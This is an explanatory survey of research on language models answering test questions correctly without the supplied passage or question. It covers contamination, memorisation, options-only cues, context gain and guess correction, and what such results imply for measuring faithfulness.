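# When language models answer correctly without the supporting context: how often, why, and what it means for measuring faithfulness

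## What a correct answer without context does and does not show

Many tests of language models pair each question with material that should supply the answer, such as a passage, an image, search results or a code repository. When researchers remove the material and ask the same questions, models often still answer correctly. This makes it harder to conclude from a correct answer that a model used the material. The problem matters most for evaluations of faithfulness, which test whether an answer is based on the material it appears to be based on.

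*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) gives one example using a passage from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. The passage describes Super Bowl 50, the American football final of February 7, 2016, and gives the venue as Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters, received the passage and the question "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?" and named the stadium and the city. It gave the same answer word for word when it received only the question.

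The model answered two more questions on that passage correctly without seeing it. When asked which colour marked the anniversary, it answered gold, but then wrongly dated the fiftieth Super Bowl, first to 2011 and then to 2022. When asked what the game would have been called in Roman numerals, it converted 50 to L, which requires no knowledge of football. A grader who compares only the final answer with the key would give full credit in each case.

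### Terms

*Context* is the material supplied with a question that should contain or support the answer. The *no-context condition* is a test run in which the model gets the question without the context. Text researchers usually call this closed-book, and image researchers call it blind. *Chance level* is the accuracy expected from picking at random, which is 25% with four options, 50% for true or false, and close to zero when the model has to write the answer itself.

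*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can produce from its trained weights, without being given a source. Researchers test for it in different ways. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) counts as known whatever a model answers correctly without context, a simple rule that also counts lucky guesses. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) counts a name from a Wikipedia passage as known if the model produces it without the passage in any of three prompt formats. By this test, models with seven or eight billion parameters knew roughly half of the names.

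*Memorisation* is narrower, and means recalling a particular text, fact or test item from training rather than inferring an answer from general knowledge. The venue of Super Bowl 50 is plausibly a memorised fact, while converting 50 to L is an inference. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, which the model may or may not have memorised. Outsiders can seldom check for it because, as da Silva and Eicher (2026) point out in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, proprietary training corpora are closed to audit, and a declared knowledge cutoff (the date at which the training data supposedly ends) cannot establish whether a particular document was included. They can check when the training data is public, and *NanoKnow* (2026) splits questions by whether the answer appears in such a corpus.

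A *cue* is a feature of the question or options that can lead a model to the right answer without the knowledge or reading the test is meant to measure. The standard example comes from natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone beat random guessing on standard test sets, although the task makes no sense without the premise.

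### Support and use

The Super Bowl passage states where the game took place, so it supports the model's answer. A context *supports* an answer if it contains enough to justify that answer, whether or not the model relied on it. The model *uses* the context if its answer depends on it. A reader can judge support by comparing the passage with the answer, but judging use requires information about the model.

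The research literature calls the pair corroborative and contributive attribution. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) defines a source as corroborative if its content supports the output, regardless of which model produced that output. Contributive attribution identifies what caused the model to produce the output. For this second kind, the paper focused on training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) applied the idea to the supplied context.

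A passage can cause a statement without supporting it, and the reverse can also happen. *ContextCite* describes a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. Nothing in the context supports the statement, yet a sentence in the context caused it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the opposite case, a hypothetical documentation snippet that correctly says a certain command works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library. The snippet supports the model's answer. But if the same fact is in the model's weights, deleting the snippet barely changes the output, and methods that score a passage by the effect of deleting it may score the snippet near zero. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that it is redundant, and someone who discards the passage because of its score may lose the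 evidence needed to check the answer.

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler question to draw the same distinction between whether a document supports an answer and how the model arrived at it. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the document it is given says so or concerns something else. *Faithfulness* is the agreement between what an answer, citation or explanation appears to rest on and what it actually rests on, so it concerns how the model arrived at the answer.

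Ordinary accuracy compares the answer only with a key, so it doesn't measure whether the context supports the answer or whether the model used the context. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with their context, but score 0.10 and 0.50 without it. The context improved the first system's score by 50 points and the second's by 10.

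### Four outcomes for one question

Asking each question twice, once with the context and once without, gives one of four results.

| With the context | Without it | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The context supplied something the model lacked |
| Right | Right | The model did not need the context; it may or may not have used it |
| Wrong | Right | The context got in the way, or the answer without it was a lucky guess |
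| Wrong | Wrong | The question is too hard, the context lacks the answer, or the key is wrong |

These are only suggestions, since a question can land in any row by luck. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark built on United Nations reports, has clear examples of the first two rows. Without the report, models could still give 2030 as the date for malaria targets, a well-known public fact. When asked what year a particular guidance initiative began, they answered with the more famous 2030 instead of the 2016 given in the report. They also answered "many" where the report names two obstacles.

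People show much the same pattern. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, had six German speakers answer questions on simplified news articles before and after seeing the text. The questions they could guess without the text were mostly about widely known events, while the ones that were hard to guess asked about the text itself, such as "What is the text about?"

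The third row is less intuitive. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model can name the director of *The Dark Knight* unaided, but an unrelated passage about medieval poetry is placed before the question. The paper cites earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which six models abandoned an answer they had from training in over 60% of cases, whether or not the added text was relevant.

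People can reasonably disagree about whether a question in the second row reveals a fault in the model. Shaier and colleagues want an ideal system to answer most questions without context, and to keep those answers when the context is irrelevant. On that view, the model did well, but the test no longer measures that model's reading on that question. A different model may still need the passage.

### Context gain and guess correction

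The simplest summary of the two runs is a subtraction, for the same model and the same questions:

context gain = accuracy with the context − accuracy without it

Trinh and colleagues call this difference the full-context gain. Säuberli and Clematide had earlier used it, under the name text informativity, to judge test questions rather than models. Having the text raised their human readers' scores by 29 points on questions written by people and by 19 points on questions written by Llama 2, an older open model from Meta.

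Accuracy without context also needs a correction for guessing, because the same raw score can mean different things in different formats. *FactoryBench* (2026) puts it this way: a score of 0.5 demonstrates nothing where chance is one half, and something where chance is one quarter. The usual correction is

k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula crudely assumes that a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × chance on average, and solving for k gives the formula. A model at chance level gets 0, a perfect one gets 1, and one below chance gets a negative score. Where the number of options varies, *MuseBench* (2026) applies the correction to each question and averages the results.

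*STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, uses negative marking, giving one point for a right answer and deducting 1/(options − 1) for a wrong one. If all questions have the same number of options, the average score equals k.

If a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right with the passage and 55 right without it, the context gain is 25 points. For the run without the passage, k = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. Negative marking gives the same result, since deducting a third of a point for each of the 45 mistakes reduces 55 points to 40. If we assume that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knew 40 answers and guessed the other 60, getting 15 of those right by luck.

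That interpretation can be badly wrong. Suppose a cue lets a model rule out two of the four options on every question, and it guesses between the other two. It will score about 50%, for a k of about 0.33, without knowing any of the answers. So k measures how far a model beats chance but not how it does so.

Across 12 models, *MGAL* reports average accuracy of 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it on four-option questions. The context gain is 42 points, and k without the document is only 0.08. On average, most of the models' accuracy on this test depended on having the document.

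Averages do not identify questions, however. In the worked example the two totals, 80 and 55, add up to 135, so at least 35 of the 100 questions must have come out right both times. At most 55 did. Everything between is possible, and the other outcomes shift accordingly:

| Outcome | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 35 | 55 |
| Right only with the passage | 45 | 25 |
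| Right only without it | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 0 | 20 |

The context gain is 25 points in both columns. It equals the number of questions answered correctly only with the passage minus the number answered correctly only without it, so questions answered correctly in both runs cancel out. With the passage, the model may have gained 25 correct answers and lost none, or gained 45 and lost 20. The published totals don't show which happened, but paired records, which give each question's result in both runs, would. Xia uses paired records, matching examples by identifier and taking the difference question by question.

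Context gain depends on both the model and the test, so it can differ between models on the same test. In *NanoKnow*, supplying context improved accuracy on SQuAD questions by a factor of 4.4 for the smallest model, 3.2 for the middle one and 2.6 for the largest, which already had more of the answers in its weights. The raw difference also ignores how much a system could have gained. Xia imagines two systems that each gain 0.30 from their context, where the relevant evidence alone would have raised one score by 0.40 and the other by 0.80. This is one reason some researchers prefer rescaled scores.

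### Needed and used

A correct no-context answer shows that the model did not need the context to get that question right on that occasion. It does not show whether the model used the context when it was there, because the model may work differently in the two runs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct may have recalled the stadium in one run and copied it from the passage in the other, and the sentence it printed would look the same. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named after this problem, in which reading and recall can produce indistinguishable text when a document overlaps with the training data.

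Some evidence suggests that models use a context even when they could have answered without it. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) examined two small models, Llama-2 and Phi-2, using causal tracing, which corrupts parts of the input and measures how far restoring one internal component brings the answer back. On 50 known facts, the effect in Llama-2 of the components that normally retrieve a fact from memory fell from 0.2 to 0.0375 when a context was present. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) tested nine models on questions where context and memory agreed. With larger contexts, about 70% of the knowledge in their responses came from the context and about 30% from memory. These are older models, and the first result rests on few examples. Even so, the results are enough to show that we can't conclude a model ignored the context just because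 it could have answered without it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) rejects the same inference in its title.

Conversely, a model that answers correctly with a supporting passage in its prompt may not have used the passage. Examining the model's internal states helps only partly. Yu and colleagues compared these states with and without a passage to distinguish passages the model had probably seen in training from newer ones. Their method scored 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, where 0.5 is chance, while methods that used only how likely the model found the text scored no higher than 0.60. But having seen a passage in training only makes recall possible, and Yu and colleagues state that their method does not show which source any single answer came from.

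## Multiple-choice questions answered from the options alone

A multiple-choice test includes the correct answer among the options, and a model can sometimes pick it out without the passage, or even without the question. The options-only condition tests the second ability by giving the model the answer options and no question. As in the no-context condition, a high score shows that the model did not need the missing text. It does not show what the model uses when that text is present, and none of these tests measures support.

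### Earlier tests with part of the input

The method of withholding part of the input comes from natural language inference, where a model labels whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs, the classifier got 67% right, compared with about a third for random guessing. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that figure and got 70% with a stronger hypothesis-only classifier.

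The cues came from the way people wrote the sentences. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. When the premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks, they contradicted it with a negation, writing that she was not taking money for them, and wrote a neutral sentence by inventing a purpose, that she was providing for her family. These are easy ways to write such sentences, and over thousands of examples, such habits let a classifier guess the label from the wording of the hypothesis. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tried the same test on ten datasets, and on six of them the hypothesis-only model clearly beat always choosing the most common label.

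In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested reading-comprehension datasets by training models on real questions with scrambled passages and on real passages with scrambled questions. On the Children's Book Test, which asks for the word missing from the sentence after a story extract, one model correctly filled in 55.7% of missing verbs from the question alone and 52.5% when it also had the story. On SQuAD, the question-only model scored 4.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 79.1 when the passage was included, and Kaushik and Lipton judged the dataset unusually well designed.

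That conclusion depended on the models of the time. The question-only model had to select its answer from scrambled text and had learned little outside the dataset. The later Qwen3-4B-Instruct could name the Super Bowl stadium from a SQuAD question alone because it had learned about the game from other text.

People can also answer reading questions without the passages. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990) found that undergraduates scored well above chance on questions from the American college-entrance exam when the passages were removed. Education Week (1994) reported on a College Board study in which having the passages raised the share of correct answers by at most 21 percentage points on any item. After the exam changed, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* still classed more than 60% of the reading items as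 flawed.

The 1990 study concluded that the exam largely measured something other than reading comprehension. Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994, according to the original team's reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. Students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal scores. This fits both views, since the exam may reward test-taking skill, or good readers may be better at working out what a missing passage said.

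Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they had answered the questions without the passages. The students most often chose answers consistent with the other questions in the set, or reconstructed the theme of the passage from all the questions and answers. Those strategies also worked best. The disagreement over whether such success is cheating or a kind of comprehension has come up again with language models.

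### Testing for memory, cues and inference

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models on the options alone, using ARC (school science questions), MMLU (questions in 57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The earlier classifiers had learned from thousands of training examples, whereas these models received between 5 and 25 examples in the prompt, each with four options and the correct letter but no question, followed by four new options. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy was significantly higher than that of always choosing the letter most often correct. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, reached an accuracy of 0.585 on HellaSwag, 0.33 above that baseline.

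The simplest explanation would be that the models had memorised the tests. To check, the researchers wrote three prompts that only a model with such a memory could answer:

- the question, with the correct answer printed in all four positions;
- the question, with four empty positions;
- the question, with no options at all.

All three prompts asked the model for the letter of the correct option. They gave no clue to which letter was correct, so a model could beat the baseline only by remembering it. Only one result beat the baseline, and only slightly. The researchers therefore rejected memorisation as the main explanation, though they conceded that they could not rule it out entirely. However, the prompts test only whether a model remembers the letter. A model that had memorised an answer's wording but not its letter would fail all three, yet could still recognise that wording among four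 options.

The researchers next tested whether the models relied on cues within individual options or on comparisons between them. They had the models judge each option true or false on its own, then converted these judgments into a score. A model received 0.5 if it marked the correct option and one other as true, since it would have to guess between the two. It received 0.25 if it marked nothing as true and zero if it marked only wrong options as true. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when judging options separately than when they saw all four together, so some of their accuracy must have come from comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better judging options one at a time.

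Finally, the models had to guess the missing question and then answer the question they had guessed. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as the plain options-only prompt. Replacing the guess with a random question from the test lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the guesses carried useful information. The researchers also read a sample of Llama 2's guesses on ARC. In 43 cases the guessed question was answerable and the final answer was correct, and 42% of these guesses meant the same as the original question. When the final answer was wrong, none of the guesses meant the same as the original.

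### Twelve reasoning models

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 stronger models and 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Every model beat chance when given only the options. GPT-5 answered ARC questions with 0.557 accuracy, or a k of 0.41 after correcting for guessing.

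Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning raised options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with at least 25 when the question was present. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly. The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option, in case the models were guessing only because they had to. When GPT-5 Mini reasoned first, the extra option lowered its accuracy on ARC from 0.529 to 0.485, still far above chance.

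The researchers read 180 reasoning traces on ARC from three models, covering both right and wrong answers, to see how the models might be choosing. They found five strategies.

| Strategy | What one trace contained |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts about an option | "Need energy to survive" is true of all living things |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing what options share | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
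| Inferring the hidden question | It must ask how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Every strategy except the use of shallow cues draws on knowledge or reasoning that the test might reasonably reward. On ARC, traces with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer, while on MMLU no strategy reliably predicted whether the answer was correct.

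The clearest difference between successes and failures was how often the guessed question matched the hidden one. Among ARC traces that inferred a question, it matched in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. These percentages exclude traces that inferred no question, so they are not shares of all correct or incorrect answers.

A reasoning trace may not describe what produced the answer, so the researchers treat the traces only as "soft evidence". Given only the trace, GPT-5 identified the option a model had picked in more than 90% of cases. When the researchers tampered with the options of 42 questions, for example by inserting "banana", the models always changed their answer or mentioned the oddity. Such checks can catch a trace that contradicts the answer or omits an obvious cue, but they would probably miss a plausible justification that a model wrote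 for an answer it had simply recognised.

A model can answer one ARC question from a shallow cue in the options, without using any chemistry. The task is to choose which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, meaning one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the answer is the car engine, which burns fuel. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because most of the objects belong in a kitchen and the engine doesn't.

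The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which also burns fuel and so is still the correct answer. Now every object could be in a kitchen. Gemini again picked an odd one out, this time the glass bottle, explaining that the others all heat or preserve things. The edit had moved the cue to a wrong option instead of removing it. This is a single example, and the researchers did not test how often such repairs work.

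### Inferring a question or remembering it

If a model infers the missing question from the options and answers it, it has arguably done what the test asks. The test-auditing tool in *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an options-only success as a shortcut only if the question the model inferred differs in meaning from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this criterion reduced the apparent shortcut rate from 83% to 6%.

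That correction assumes that when a model's question matches the original, the model inferred it from the options. But the same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA items on the web, so a model may have seen many of them in training and memorized which question went with which options. *From Small to Large* (2026) instead uses question recovery to test whether models have memorized a benchmark. The strongest of its 12 models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical questions from their options, and models that scored higher on the ordinary test also reconstructed more. A better model might both memorize more and infer more, so question recovery alone can't distinguish memorization from inference.

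In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested for memory more directly, using 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. One asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", while a wrong one is to perform "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code could recognise the legal phrase without seeing the question.

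Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly from the options alone. Ovcharov showed it each set of options in eight random orders, and it got 1,419 questions right all eight times, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could usually guess. On the remaining 8,128, GPT-5.6 still scored 0.515 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.493, so a stronger model may easily guess questions that a weaker one can't.

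A model can score above 0.25 without using the content of the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.292 on the same questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. To estimate the score that letter preference alone would produce, Ovcharov multiplied how often a model chose each letter by how often that letter was correct, then added the four products. For Llama this gives 0.287, almost its entire score. GPT-5.6 scored 0.265 above its estimate, and Gemini scored 0.240 above. Only four of the 18 models exceeded their estimates by more than 0.031.

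The questions had been public since July 2024, so the strong models could have seen them in training. To test for this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option at a time and asked models to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wrong options, so a model can't derive their wording from the law. Gemini reproduced 8.6% of them almost word for word, which suggests some exposure to the exam. But when given only the options, it was no more accurate on those questions than on the rest. Ovcharov found no sign that memory of the exam explained the high scores, and thinks it more likely that the models recognised which option sounded like real law. Such recognition draws on parametric knowledge of the subject and requires neither a shallow cue nor a guess at the question.

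How well a model can answer from the options alone depends heavily on their format. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-option questions list several statements and then offer choices such as "i and iii". These choices are meaningless without the statements, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.228 when given only the options, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance.

### Questions written by models

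Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, tested models on questions they could not answer from factual knowledge or memory of a published test. They asked 13 models to invent concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion, and to write four-option questions about them as though they were real. Other models chose the question-writer's answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

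In a second version, the writing model first wrote a paragraph explaining its invented concept and then a question that the paragraph could answer. The answering model saw the question and options but not the paragraph. In this no-context condition, accuracy rose to 86%, excluding questions the models refused to answer. Correcting for guessing gives a k of 0.81, even though the concepts were invented and the answering model could not have known about them.

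The researchers could explain only part of how models answer from the options alone. In the version with paragraphs, most of the models used to write questions made the correct option the longest of the four more than half the time. Choosing the option that an open model scored as the least surprising reply gave the correct answer about a third of the time on the first set of questions and about half the time on the second. The researchers guessed at 340 questions themselves and did much worse than the models. Models also did somewhat better on questions written by themselves or by closely related models, and older models such as GPT-NeoX 20B did not show the effect. Zhou and colleagues suspect that recent models have picked up similar habits from similar training.

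If the same model writes both the passage and the questions for a reading test, another model may answer most of the questions correctly without reading the passage. A high score will then reflect what the two models have in common. The figures come from models available in 2024, so a new test would need its own run without the passage.

Other evidence also suggests models share writing habits. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on hypotheses from one model did much better on hypotheses from other models than on those written by people. Mixing human and model writing can also create a cue. HellaSwag, which pairs correct answers written by people with wrong ones written by a model, had the highest options-only accuracy in the 2024 experiment by Balepur and colleagues.

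*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests that the growing use of model-written options is making shortcuts worse. It reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, with neither the image nor the question. Its base model, Qwen3-4B, got less from the options when the researchers only prompted it than when they trained it on the task. A trained classifier measures how much information the options contain, which may be more than an ordinary model would use.

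Models can also write a supposedly wrong option that is actually correct. One question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", but a model added "does not change" as a wrong option. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with this kind of fault rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. Scores fell as intended, but partly because some questions now had two correct answers.

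### Being able to ignore the question

A high options-only score shows that a model could have ignored the question. It doesn't show that the model did ignore it, and a low score doesn't show that the test is sound, though critics often draw these conclusions.

Feng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with low scores by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. Together, the two words indicated whether the premise supported the hypothesis, contradicted it, or did neither, but neither word was useful alone. For example, A with B meant support, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neither. A model given only the hypothesis could therefore learn nothing from its code word, while a model given both sentences could score 100% without understanding either.

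They found a milder version of this in the real dataset. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised their hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, and the classifier solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. Given the word "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", it correctly predicted a contradiction. People near cameras in the training data were usually smiling. So a model may use part of the context and still rely on a cue.

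Srikanth and Rudinger tested the opposite inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They mostly picked examples that a model could label correctly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. In one example, the hypothesis was that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicted this because it was set in a lush green field, and the new premise was set in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same label as before, which would now be wrong.

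They made 600 such edits and tested models that had always seen the full input in training but could have learned the same cues. For most kinds of label change, these models got between 75% and 90% of the edited examples right, but when the label changed from neutral to supported, accuracy was only 42%. So the models usually, but not always, responded to the context even where they could have answered without it.

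*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* swapped part of the input, such as the premise, for one from an unrelated example and counted how often the model changed its answer. Across ten datasets, models' reliance on the remaining part depended mainly on the dataset. As GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, it became more accurate but changed its answer less often after a swap, so a more accurate model may be using the context less.

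The evidence for multiple-choice tests is less direct. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) looked for models that ranked highly on an ordinary test but fell in the rankings on a version designed to penalise reliance on the options, and concluded that the ordinary test may still rank models reliably. In the 12-model study, Balepur and colleagues found wide gaps between full and options-only accuracy on ARC and MMLU, so the questions clearly contributed to the models' scores on those tests. On SuperGPQA, the gap was small for GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R when they answered directly, so much of their ordinary score could have come from the options. The gap widened when the models wrote out their reasoning.

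## Questions about novels and articles the model has already read

A model has probably seen a famous novel or Wikipedia page in training, along with reviews, summaries and other pages that repeat the same facts, so careful wording of the options doesn't prevent it from answering from memory. If it correctly answers a question about a passage from such a text, it may have read the answer in the passage, remembered it, or both. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) gives this as a reason not to base reading tests on real people and events. Withholding the passage shows whether a model needed it, but not whether the passage supports the answer or whether the model used it when it was available.

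### Closed-book question answering

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, wanted to know how much knowledge a model could store. They took T5, a language model from Google, and trained it further on questions and answers from three datasets, leaving out the documents supplied with the questions. They called the task closed-book question answering, after exams that students have to take from memory.

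Larger T5 models did better on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The smallest got 29.1% right, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, got 50.1%. Further training on filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised the largest model's score to 60.5%.

A low no-context score on written answers can understate how many questions a model can answer correctly, because strict grading rejects some correct answers. Roberts and colleagues reread 150 answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong on Natural Questions, a set of real web queries. In 20 cases the model had only phrased the answer differently, and in another 20 it had given a correct answer missing from the answer key. For example, the model named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center as the place where the US launches space shuttles, but the key accepted only "florida". Another 17 questions made no sense without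 a date or a particular article. Allowing for these problems raised the estimated accuracy from about 36% to 57.8%.

### NovelQA

In *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) applied the closed-book test to 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, 65 of them in the public domain. People who knew the novels well, mostly literature students, wrote the questions and answers. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing among four options and once in its own words.

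| Accuracy (%) | Options, with novel | Options, without | Own words, with novel | Own words, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.80 | 60.94 | 46.88 | 34.30 |
| Claude 2.1 | 66.84 | 51.77 | 46.04 | 22.36 |
| InternLM2-20B | 49.18 | 33.05 | 32.37 | 15.51 |
| InternLM2-7B | 43.51 | 33.58 | 30.90 | 14.12 |

Without the novels, GPT-4 scored 60.9% when it chose from four options and 34% when it wrote its own answers. Guessing explains about half of this 27-point gap. Corrected for guessing, the multiple-choice score is (0.609 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 48%. Guessing adds almost nothing to the score for written answers.

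The options probably explain much of the rest. A model may recognise a name it couldn't have produced, or rule out an option that doesn't fit the book. GPT-4 also wrote the wrong options while people wrote the right ones, and that difference can hint at the right answer, as it may have done in HellaSwag. A fifth of the questions ask how many times something happens in the novel. The grader rejected rough numbers, and GPT-4 got only 21% of these questions right when answering in its own words, even with the novel. With options, the four models got between 39% and 50%.

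Supplying the novel raised GPT-4's score by only about 11 points on multiple-choice questions and 13 points when it answered in its own words. This may be partly because GPT-4 didn't see all of the text, rather than because it remembered the novels well. The novels average more than 200,000 tokens (word fragments), and GPT-4 could take only 128,000, so the researchers cut off the ends of the longer ones. When the evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 scored 59% on multiple-choice questions and 32% in its own words. These scores are close to its overall scores without any novel, as expected if much of the evidence was missing. Claude 2.1, which could take 200,000 tokens, gained 15 and 24 points.

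The prompts also listed all the questions about a novel together, so a model could use characters and events mentioned in one question to answer another, much as students did when they took the SAT without the passages.

### Invented documents

Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *REPLIQA*, tried to rule out answers from memory by paying people to write 17,954 articles, each about 1,000 words long, about invented people, places and events. Other workers wrote five questions about each article after seeing only a summary of it. A third group answered the questions from the full article and marked about a fifth of them unanswerable.

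TriviaQA worked in the opposite order, taking questions from quiz websites and then searching Wikipedia and the web for documents that might answer them. Quiz questions are written to be answered from memory, so a model that has learned a lot of trivia can often answer them without the document.

Monteiro and colleagues tested both datasets with and without the documents. The scores below measure recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's response.

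| Recall (%) | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, without | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |

On TriviaQA, three of these models did slightly better without the document, perhaps because the document contained distracting material. On RepLiQA, all four did much worse without it. The scores without documents leave out RepLiQA's unanswerable questions, so the last two columns may not cover exactly the same questions.

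GPT-3.5 matched the key exactly on only 0.02% of questions, so its 34.7% doesn't mean that it knew a third of the invented facts. Long answers tend to include some of the right words by chance, and some keys repeat words from the question. The prompt told models to say when they lacked the information, and GPT-4o may have scored lowest partly because it did so more often.

Invented documents have weaknesses of their own. In RepLiQA, 25 of them end with a note that the conclusion was left out at the user's request, which suggests that a language model wrote some of the text, although the instructions forbade it. This matters because models are unusually good at guessing what other models invent. Models scored low without the documents in 2024, which limits how much such guessing could have helped them then. Models can also train on invented documents once they are public. Monteiro and colleagues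 released theirs in five batches, the last due in June 2025, so a model from 2026 may have trained on all of them.

### Public documents that few people discuss

A document can be public and still be hard for models to remember. UN reports are freely available, but the models in *MGAL*, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 0.31, close to chance, when they had neither the reports nor web access.

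The models could still answer questions about facts that many other documents repeat, such as the official designation of a well-known UN document, but they failed on details specific to one report.

Models score much higher without context on tests based on better-known material. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude answered between 31% and 78% of questions in existing retrieval benchmarks without any context. When a model wrote new questions, the range fell only to between 18% and 53%. A more controlled rewriting method brought GPT-5 down to 1.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. New wording alone therefore doesn't stop models from answering without context if the facts behind the questions are familiar.

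Whether a person can answer a question unaided is a poor guide to whether a model can. In *OenoBench*, Khudov (2026) had a person try a sample of wine questions without the facts they were based on, and the person solved about 12%. A panel of three models judged about 83% to be solvable from general knowledge. Khudov thinks the models had learned so much about wine that they overestimated what counts as general knowledge. But that knowledge also lets a model answer without the source.

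Very recent news avoids much of this difficulty, because neither people nor models have had a chance to learn it. In *OKBench* (2025), which generates questions from fresh articles, people chose the right option 10% of the time before reading the articles and every time afterwards. This advantage lasts only until models train on the articles.

### How much of a book models can reproduce

A model's success on questions about a novel is less surprising if it can recite that novel. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this throughout the book. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

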